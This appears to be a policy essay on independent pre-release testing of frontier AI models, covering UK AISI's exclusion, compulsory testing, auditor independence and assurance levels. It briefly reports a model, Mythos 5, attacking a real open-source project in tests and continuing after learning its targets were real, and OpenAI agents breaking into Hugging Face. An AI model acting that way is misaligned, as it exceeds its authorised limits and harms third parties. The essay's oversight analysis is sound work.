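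Meanwhile, the institute and Anthropic had kept working together on the July incident. Both published analyses of it on 23 October, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the transcript and found that Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of runs, against 0–13% for three other models. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 often carried on even after learning repeatedly that its targets were real people. Companies seldom do this sort of work with a regulator or tester they have fallen out with.

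### A delay that outlasts the launch

The episode can be read as a minor delay in which the Americans wanted to test first, the British institute waited its turn, and the two governments settled the matter a few weeks later. Astra, the October analyses and the November tests all support this reading, which is probably right about the relationship between the institute and the developers.

It is less convincing as a description of what the institute can do for a particular model. If a delay lasts beyond the launch, the institute can no longer influence how the model is launched. After a model goes on sale, a company can still make a change as large as Anthropic's 2025 restructuring of its safeguards, but by then customers, and perhaps attackers, will have been using the weaker version. Selling Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, only to approved partners reduced this risk, but Fable 5.1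 was available to everyone.

Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the Telegraph's report. Mythos 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so the delay lasted for more than half the time that Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's newest Mythos model. An institute that had received Mythos 5.1 in mid-October would have finished a 20-day evaluation at about the time Mythos 5.2 came out.

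If Anthropic itself decided on the exclusion, Britain would need a way to compel the company, such as a contract or a law. If the White House decided, Britain would need an agreement with Washington, and a contract with Anthropic might have made no difference. Under voluntary access, the institute had neither and had to rely on a minister's lobbying.

### The British debate on compulsory testing

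The governing Labour Party has talked about binding rules for some time. In *Safety of AI*, the Labour MP Glindon tells constituents that the government is committed to binding requirements on companies that develop the most advanced models, and that specialist regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Ministers have lately emphasised oversight at the point of use. In April 2026 Narayan answered a question about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that UK AISI's role is to build up evidence about the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

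Narayan gave his fullest defence of voluntary testing at the hearing on 8 July, after Maynard pointed out that UK AISI has no statutory authority to make companies hand over models before release. Narayan replied that the outcome mattered more than the mechanism. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had access before release because of a law. He said Britain was the only country besides the United States to have evaluated closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, and that it had done so by building an institute good enough that companies wanted to work with it. He did not rule out legislation, but he thought anyone proposing a different mechanism should have to show that it would do better.

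His comparison with other countries was reasonable in July. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, but it does not routinely test models before release.

The events of September weakened Narayan's main argument. UK AISI was as capable on 1 September as it had been in July, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. A tester's skill makes a company more willing to share a model, but it did not outweigh whatever reason Anthropic or the White House had for withholding this one. Narayan had partly conceded the point at the hearing, where he called Britain's access "very tenuous". He also rejected Maynard's complaint that Britain got only second looks at new models, insisting that it had "a first look". Under the policy the American official described, Britain could get at most a second look.

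Parliament's science committee raised the question again on 4 September, before the exclusion became public. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October, NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that some politicians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to regulate American developers more strictly. Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" in international talks on AI, which gives him a reason to avoid a public quarrel with Washington.

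### What a duty would have to specify

A law requiring developers to "submit frontier models for testing" would leave most of the difficult choices open, including which models it covers. UK AISI acknowledges that its way of choosing systems is imperfect and could miss some that pose a risk. It hopes to develop a better method for predicting which systems will bring a worrying jump in capability. An institute can revise its choices every month, but a company that could be fined needs to know in advance whether the law covers its model.

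The law would also have to specify when testing begins. UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals through a model's life, for example when a model still in training outperforms the best existing models. If the duty began only at release, a developer could hand over the model the day before. Starting earlier would give testers time to affect the safeguards, but the duty would then cover models that the developer may never release.

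eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether a duty would cover only the underlying model or also an agent equipped with tools, passwords and network access. The July incidents involved agents, so a test of the model alone could miss the behaviour that matters. The law would need to specify the safeguards as well. A developer could otherwise comply by supplying only the production model.

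If American agencies took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, and the British institute then took the 20 business days that the European code recommends, they would hold a model for nearly two months. Anthropic has been releasing new Mythos models about every ten weeks. A workable duty would probably have to let the two governments test at the same time, which the White House did not want in September.

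Finally, Parliament would have to decide what happens after a bad test result. Requiring developers to submit models for testing would not by itself give UK AISI the power to block a release, and UK AISI can currently do neither. When Maynard observed that Britain could not stop a model from being released, Narayan agreed and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either.

Developers might also share less with UK AISI if it could penalise them. They have given it internal documents and custom configurations that a law might never require. *Looking ahead* (2025), which considers how UK AISI could cooperate with the European Union's AI Office, lists the AI Office's role as a regulator among the differences the two have to bear in mind. Parliament could avoid some of this problem by leaving testing to UK AISI and giving enforcement to another body.

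### Reaching a foreign developer

Narayan told MPs that none of the three companies is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there, which limits what the government can do. Britain has more leverage over Google DeepMind than over the other two because its headquarters are in London, although its parent company is American.

Parliament can in principle make laws about what foreign companies do abroad, but such laws are hard to enforce, so governments usually make these duties a condition of selling a product in their own market. A British duty of that kind would not apply to a model that no one in Britain could use, and on a simple reading Mythos 5.1 is such a model.

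The answer changes if the duty applies to the underlying model rather than the product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so if Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in Britain, a law could have required it to supply those weights, in the least restricted version it had, for testing before the launch. The law would not have covered Claude Mythos Preview, which had no public counterpart when Anthropic announced it in April. To cover a model like that, Parliament would have to require developers to have all their most advanced models tested before selling any of them in Britain. Companies could reasonably object that this was a large demand from a fairly small market, and some might leave.

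A British law requiring developers to share models would also have had limited force against the US government. The White House's request in September apparently had no legal order behind it, so Anthropic could have replied that British law obliged it to share the model, and might have welcomed the excuse. But the US government could then have used export controls, as it did in June. A company facing conflicting laws would almost certainly obey the American one, since its staff, computers and most valuable contracts are largely in the United States. Compulsory testing would therefore secure the institute's access if a developer were reluctant, and to some extent if a willing developer came under informal pressure, but not if the US government banned sharing.

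Narayan said that Britain has no statutory authority over Chinese open models, but UK AISI can download and alter them as soon as a developer publishes them, when everyone else can too.

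## Standards of independence applied to the programmes

A law that guaranteed testers access to a model would not make them independent, because a company could comply and still pay the testers, choose what they examined or hold back their report. Independence can be split into seven questions: who selects the tester, who pays, who sets the scope of the test, who controls access, who approves publication, whether the tester can verify which version it received, and whether anyone must act on the findings. Testers are often independent in some of these respects but not others. UK AISI, for example, is publicly funded but still lost access to Anthropic's newest model in September 2026.

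### What evaluators and auditors ask for

METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards, the first of which is AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes its own practices under five of the standard's headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

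SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received, how long it had them, and whether that access was enough. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses whether it was funded. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds anything that could help someone cause biological harm, and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions.

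The rule on unfavourable findings is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI contract clause that requires written approval before any publication. SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models before release, so either it signed better terms or it relies on OpenAI not to withhold approval. AEF-1 commits the evaluators that adopt it. They can turn down work on worse terms, but the developer can then hire a less strict evaluator.

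Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, borrow more from accountancy. They want the lead auditor to hold no shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold. Audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting and publish their financial ties. People who move between a developer and an auditor should observe a cooling-off period. Because experts are scarce, a recent employee could still work on a narrow technical part of an audit led by someone else.

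Firms should also avoid depending on one client. In other fields, the usual limit on fees from a single client is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit of an AI developer might cost $1 million, so a firm would need annual fees of about $6.7 million to keep that one audit within 15%. Specialised evaluators would struggle to meet the limit because there are so few frontier developers to sell to, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher one.

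Brundage and colleagues consider a fee that doesn't depend on the results insufficient, since the auditor may still want the next contract. They called for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that do not go through the audited company. They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A tester following that rule would report such a refusal as a finding about the company, if it were free to publish.

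The paper itself shows how hard it is to avoid conflicts of interest in a small field. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote it, and these organisations would get more work if developers bought more audits. AVERI, the lead author's institute, has raised $7.5 million from funders including the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Two authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, and the paper suggests that insurers might be well placed to pay auditors. The paper discloses the affiliations, and most of its rules are ordinary practice in finance, so these ties are more a reason to read it carefully than to disbelieve it.

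### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, the auditor should be able to detect deliberate deception by the company.

| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
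| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with classifiers on or off; a little internal information | Gaps between a company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; the ability to remove every mitigation; internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
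| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that even the best-resourced experts do not know | Several million dollars a year |

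The paper says the costs are loose guesses. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The upper two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, but with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

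Independence rules get stricter as auditors get more access. An AAL-1 auditor must disclose its conflicts of interest, and an AAL-2 auditor must also have cooling-off periods and a range of clients. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the audited company.

On this scale, an auditor can already switch classifiers off at AAL-1, and the higher levels mostly add ways to check what the company says about itself. For example, a tester who had a helpful-only model for three weeks and found that it could write working exploits would have solid evidence about that model, but would still be relying on the company's assurance that it was not running a more dangerous one internally.

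Some recent tests fall short even of AAL-1. Apollo Research had access to GPT‑6 Astra for three days, while an AAL-1 audit normally takes a few weeks. The British and American institutes worked on Anthropic's classifiers for about a year and used internal documents, which is closer to AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor would also rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, interview staff in several departments and confirm that the public was getting the model the auditor had tested. Anthropic's account of the collaboration doesn't mention any of these steps.

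### Outside testing as a complement

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, gives outside assessors a smaller role. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a process in which a company's internal teams first assess what a model can do and then the protections around it. Outside assessments can support both stages "where appropriate" by confirming the company's results, testing them by independent methods or supplying expertise that the company lacks.

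This has some merit. An internal team knows the model better than any visitor could and has far more computing power, and someone inside the company has to decide whether to release it. A biologist who checks one doubtful result in a week may be more useful than a general auditor who spends that week learning how the company works.

Using outside testing as a complement to internal testing works less well when the two teams disagree, because the company can weigh an unwelcome finding against its own results and release the model anyway, perhaps without telling anyone. An auditor would publish an opinion that the company could dispute but not discard. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, objected more broadly that companies write their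 own tests and then grade themselves, which can bias the results.

European regulators have not yet decided how independent outside evaluators must be when developers appoint them under the EU code. In June 2026 the AI Office asked experts what it should require, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

### Four testers compared

The table applies the seven questions to the main kinds of tester. "Not public" means an answer may exist but the parties have not disclosed it.

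| Question | UK AISI | CAISI (now CAISSI) | Contracted evaluator | Vetted academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | The British government set it up; each developer decides whether to admit it | The US government set it up; each developer decides whether to sign an agreement | The developer | The developer, from among applicants |
| Who pays? | The British public | The US public | The developer, or donors where the evaluator declines payment | A university or grant; the developer often adds credits |
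| Who sets the scope? | The institute, within the access it gets | The center and other agencies; the White House's part is not public | The two sides negotiate; most contracts are not public | The researcher, within the developer's priorities and usage rules |
| Who controls access? | The developer, and in September 2026 apparently the White House | The developer | The developer | The developer |
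| Who approves publication? | The institute publishes selectively; developers' rights are not public | The executive branch; developers' rights are not public | Often the developer, with narrower rights in some recent contracts | Usually nobody for work on public models; the developer under a contract like Greenblatt's |
| Can the tester verify the version? | Not public | Not public | Only in part; it relies mostly on the developer's word | Only in part, by comparison with the public product |
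| Must anyone act on the findings? | No | No | No general duty; some OpenAI assessors report to a board committee | No |

Government testers have the most financial independence, and academics who use public models have the most freedom to publish. No group does well on independence of access, because the developer can end the arrangement whether testers use a production model or one with every safeguard removed.

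### What removing the safeguards changes

Access to a helpful-only model makes findings about capability more accurate, but it does not appear to make testers more independent. Testers with the deepest access have mostly been easier to exclude and less free to publish than those with less access.

UK AISI received unprotected models from Anthropic in 2025 and helped the company rebuild its safeguards, but a year later it was given no access to Mythos 5.1. Under OpenAI's published clauses, results from a helpful-only version stay confidential longest, while someone who buys an ordinary account can publish what they find. Using a helpful-only version also makes a tester more dependent on the developer. Only Anthropic can supply a helpful-only Claude, and if it declines, a tester cannot buy one elsewhere or ask another laboratory to repeat the work.

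METR's test of GPT‑5.6 Sol is the best evidence that deep access and fairly free publication can go together, but METR could publish that freely only because OpenAI agreed not to use its full right of review. The Associated Press similarly points out that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit the access of the evaluators they have been promoting and dispense with their evaluations.

This pattern rests on a handful of cases, but there is an obvious reason for it. Switching off a filter changes what the model will answer, but what happens to that answer still depends on the contract or the lack of one.

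### Knowing which version arrived

A tester who cannot tell which model it is testing may produce accurate findings about the wrong model. This happens both accidentally and deliberately. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute a compressed or weaker model when their servers are overloaded, or update a model during an evaluation, without telling the evaluator.

Testers can use a statistical signature to check whether the public model is the one they tested. They send the same prompts many times to the test version and, after launch, to the public one, then compare how often each answer appears. If the patterns match closely, the two are probably the same model. A tool called stampr-AI already monitors public models for changes in this way.

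Comparing a model's signature with the public model's should work fairly well for a normal model with its filters off. It works badly for a helpful-only model, whose signature should differ from the public model's anyway. The tester therefore can't use a mismatch to tell a genuine helpful-only version from one that the developer built on an older, weaker model.

The tester could instead compare the two versions on harmless tasks that neither refuses. With 400 tasks for each version and success rates around 60%, a gap of less than about seven percentage points could be chance, so the check would catch only a crude substitution. It would also miss a version that was weaker only at biology. Stronger proof would need tamper-resistant records showing that both versions came from the same original training, which the paper places at AAL-3 and above. Without such records, the tester is largely trusting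 the developer that the versions match, which is what matters most for interpreting a low score.

### Independence from government

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. Public funding helps reduce commercial influence but can increase political influence.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then dropped him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start.

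It was fair to ask about Burns's past, because a director who had just left a developer would be testing former colleagues' work. The auditing paper's cooling-off rule is meant for people in that position. But such a rule applies to everyone and sets a waiting period in advance, and it would have covered Burns's time at OpenAI too. If the Post's account is right, the White House objected to one company, which the administration had been fighting since February, and that looks more like politics than managing a conflict of interest.

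Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. The department gave no reason, Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. By then the White House had apparently been helping to run the center for some time. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report in The Information that around April the commerce secretary had invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage it. Cairncross's office later asked developers to hold back models from UK AISI. In October the administration planned to have three senior staff report directly to Kratsios and Cairncross. Cairncross lost his job in November, days after a run of national technology outages, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages*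 (2026).

None of this shows that anyone altered a test result. But the center had stopped publishing, so outsiders would be unlikely to find out if someone had. The people running it have also seen that their jobs depend on the White House, which gives them a reason to be cautious with results the White House would dislike.

Some arguments favor keeping the center close to decision-makers. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A tester who works near decision-makers is also more likely to be heard than one in a remote NIST office.

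CAISI's focus on national security is a separate problem. Its staff study "demonstrable risks", and Reuters says they aim to limit American adversaries' opportunities to develop chemical or biological weapons with AI or to corrupt the data American models learn from. Helpful-only models suit that work well. But the auditing paper's list of risks also includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which a national security tester has little reason to examine. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration's framing of model safety as national security overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

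An agency's remit may also affect which findings it publishes. An agency charged with countering foreign adversaries can more easily publish the faults of a Chinese model than those of an American one that the government uses. This is a reason to run the tests in CAISI's DeepSeek reports on American models too and publish the results in the same form, though it doesn't make the DeepSeek reports wrong.

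UK AISI has been more stable and publishes more, but it is also part of a government with other interests. That government has signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI about public services and the economy, and its AI minister lobbies for the institute's access. A harsh public report on either company would be awkward for the minister, though there is no evidence that UK AISI has softened a report for this reason.

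### The case for close cooperation

In response, developers and institutes can make a strong case that their way of working gets problems fixed. The institutes' work in 2025 led OpenAI to repair faults in its products and Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Frequent conversations with engineers helped, as did internal documents that a company might hesitate to give an auditor who planned to publish a verdict.

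An arm's-length audit could well have missed some of those faults. An auditor who arrives for three weeks, takes nothing on trust and avoids friendly contact with the engineers will waste time on questions that a short conversation would have settled. The auditor may also report a fault months after the developer could have repaired it. Customers and people who might be harmed by a misused model benefit more from an early repair than from a well-written criticism.

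Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They expect auditors to collaborate actively with the company and give it a chance to fix problems before publication. They would object to the same people both improving the safeguards and auditing them. A tester who has spent a year improving a set of filters has a stake in their being good, much as a consultant who designed a company's accounts would be a poor choice to audit them. UK AISI largely avoided this conflict of interest in 2025 by publishing no verdict on the safeguards it had helped to improve.

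The reply is right about fixes, but readers still have only the developer's opinion on whether the repaired system is safe enough. UK AISI could separate the two roles by keeping one team working with the developer's engineers and having another, which took no part in the repairs, test the finished system and publish its findings. That would cost more and require more specialists and a second period of access, and developers have been reluctant to extend access even for one team.

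### Remedies

The remedies on offer address different questions, and none covers all seven.

| Remedy | Questions it could answer | Questions it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published access terms | Readers would learn who decides each matter | The same people would still decide |
| Pooled funding | Who pays; perhaps who selects the tester | Access, publication and the duty to act |
| Audits required by law | Whether a developer can avoid an audit | Selection, payment and publication, unless the law sets them |
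| A statutory basis for CAISI | Who sets its scope and whether it must publish, if Congress says so | Access, unless Congress also makes testing compulsory |
| Amodei's proposal | Access, verification of versions, and whether anyone can act on a bad result | Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and who approves their reports |

Publishing the terms of access would be the easiest step. A developer could state which versions a tester received, for how many days, who paid and who could change the report, without revealing any test questions. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Publishing the terms would let readers discount a favourable report from a tester who had three days and needed permission to publish, though publication alone would take no power away from developers.

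Pooled funding would do more to make evaluators financially independent of developers. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that a regulator or independent body used to hire evaluators. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The paper says there is little evidence on how well any of these options work, and it recommends none in particular. The sums needed would not be large. CAISI's whole allocation of $10 million a year would buy at most ten audits at AAL-2. But an evaluator paid from a fund would still need the developer to provide a model, and might be lenient with the company to keep that access.

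Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law's effect will depend largely on what counts as independent, since a company that picks and pays its own auditor every year keeps many of the advantages it has now. Annual audits are also slow for this industry. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release roughly five new Mythos models between audits. The auditing paper recommends yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's risk management, with extra reviews for new releases and constant automated checks on the product.

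The voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September also promises "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That covers a model that breaks into a network without being told to, but arguably not one that works as designed for a user who wants to make a weapon, which is the case where testers most need a helpful-only version.

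Establishing CAISI in statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center or move it into the White House. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for making it a permanent unit within NIST, MeriTalk reports. That would not by itself have protected Burns or made the center publish anything. For that, Congress would have to add rules on how directors are appointed and removed, a duty to report, and a budget. Developers could still decline to take part, and the main bill to make testing compulsory would assign it to the NSA.

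Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the broadest proposal in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Resident evaluators could watch a model being built, which is probably the most practical way to know where a helpful-only version came from. They would also get to know and perhaps like the people they were checking, so the rules on cooling-off and rotating staff would matter more for them than for visiting evaluators.

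Of these remedies, only Amodei's would allow a bad result to stop a developer from going ahead. It would also make the government's own independence far more important. An administration that can block a company's training and replace the head of the agency that tests the company's models could present a political decision as a safety finding. If Congress granted the power to block training, it would need to protect the testers in the same law.
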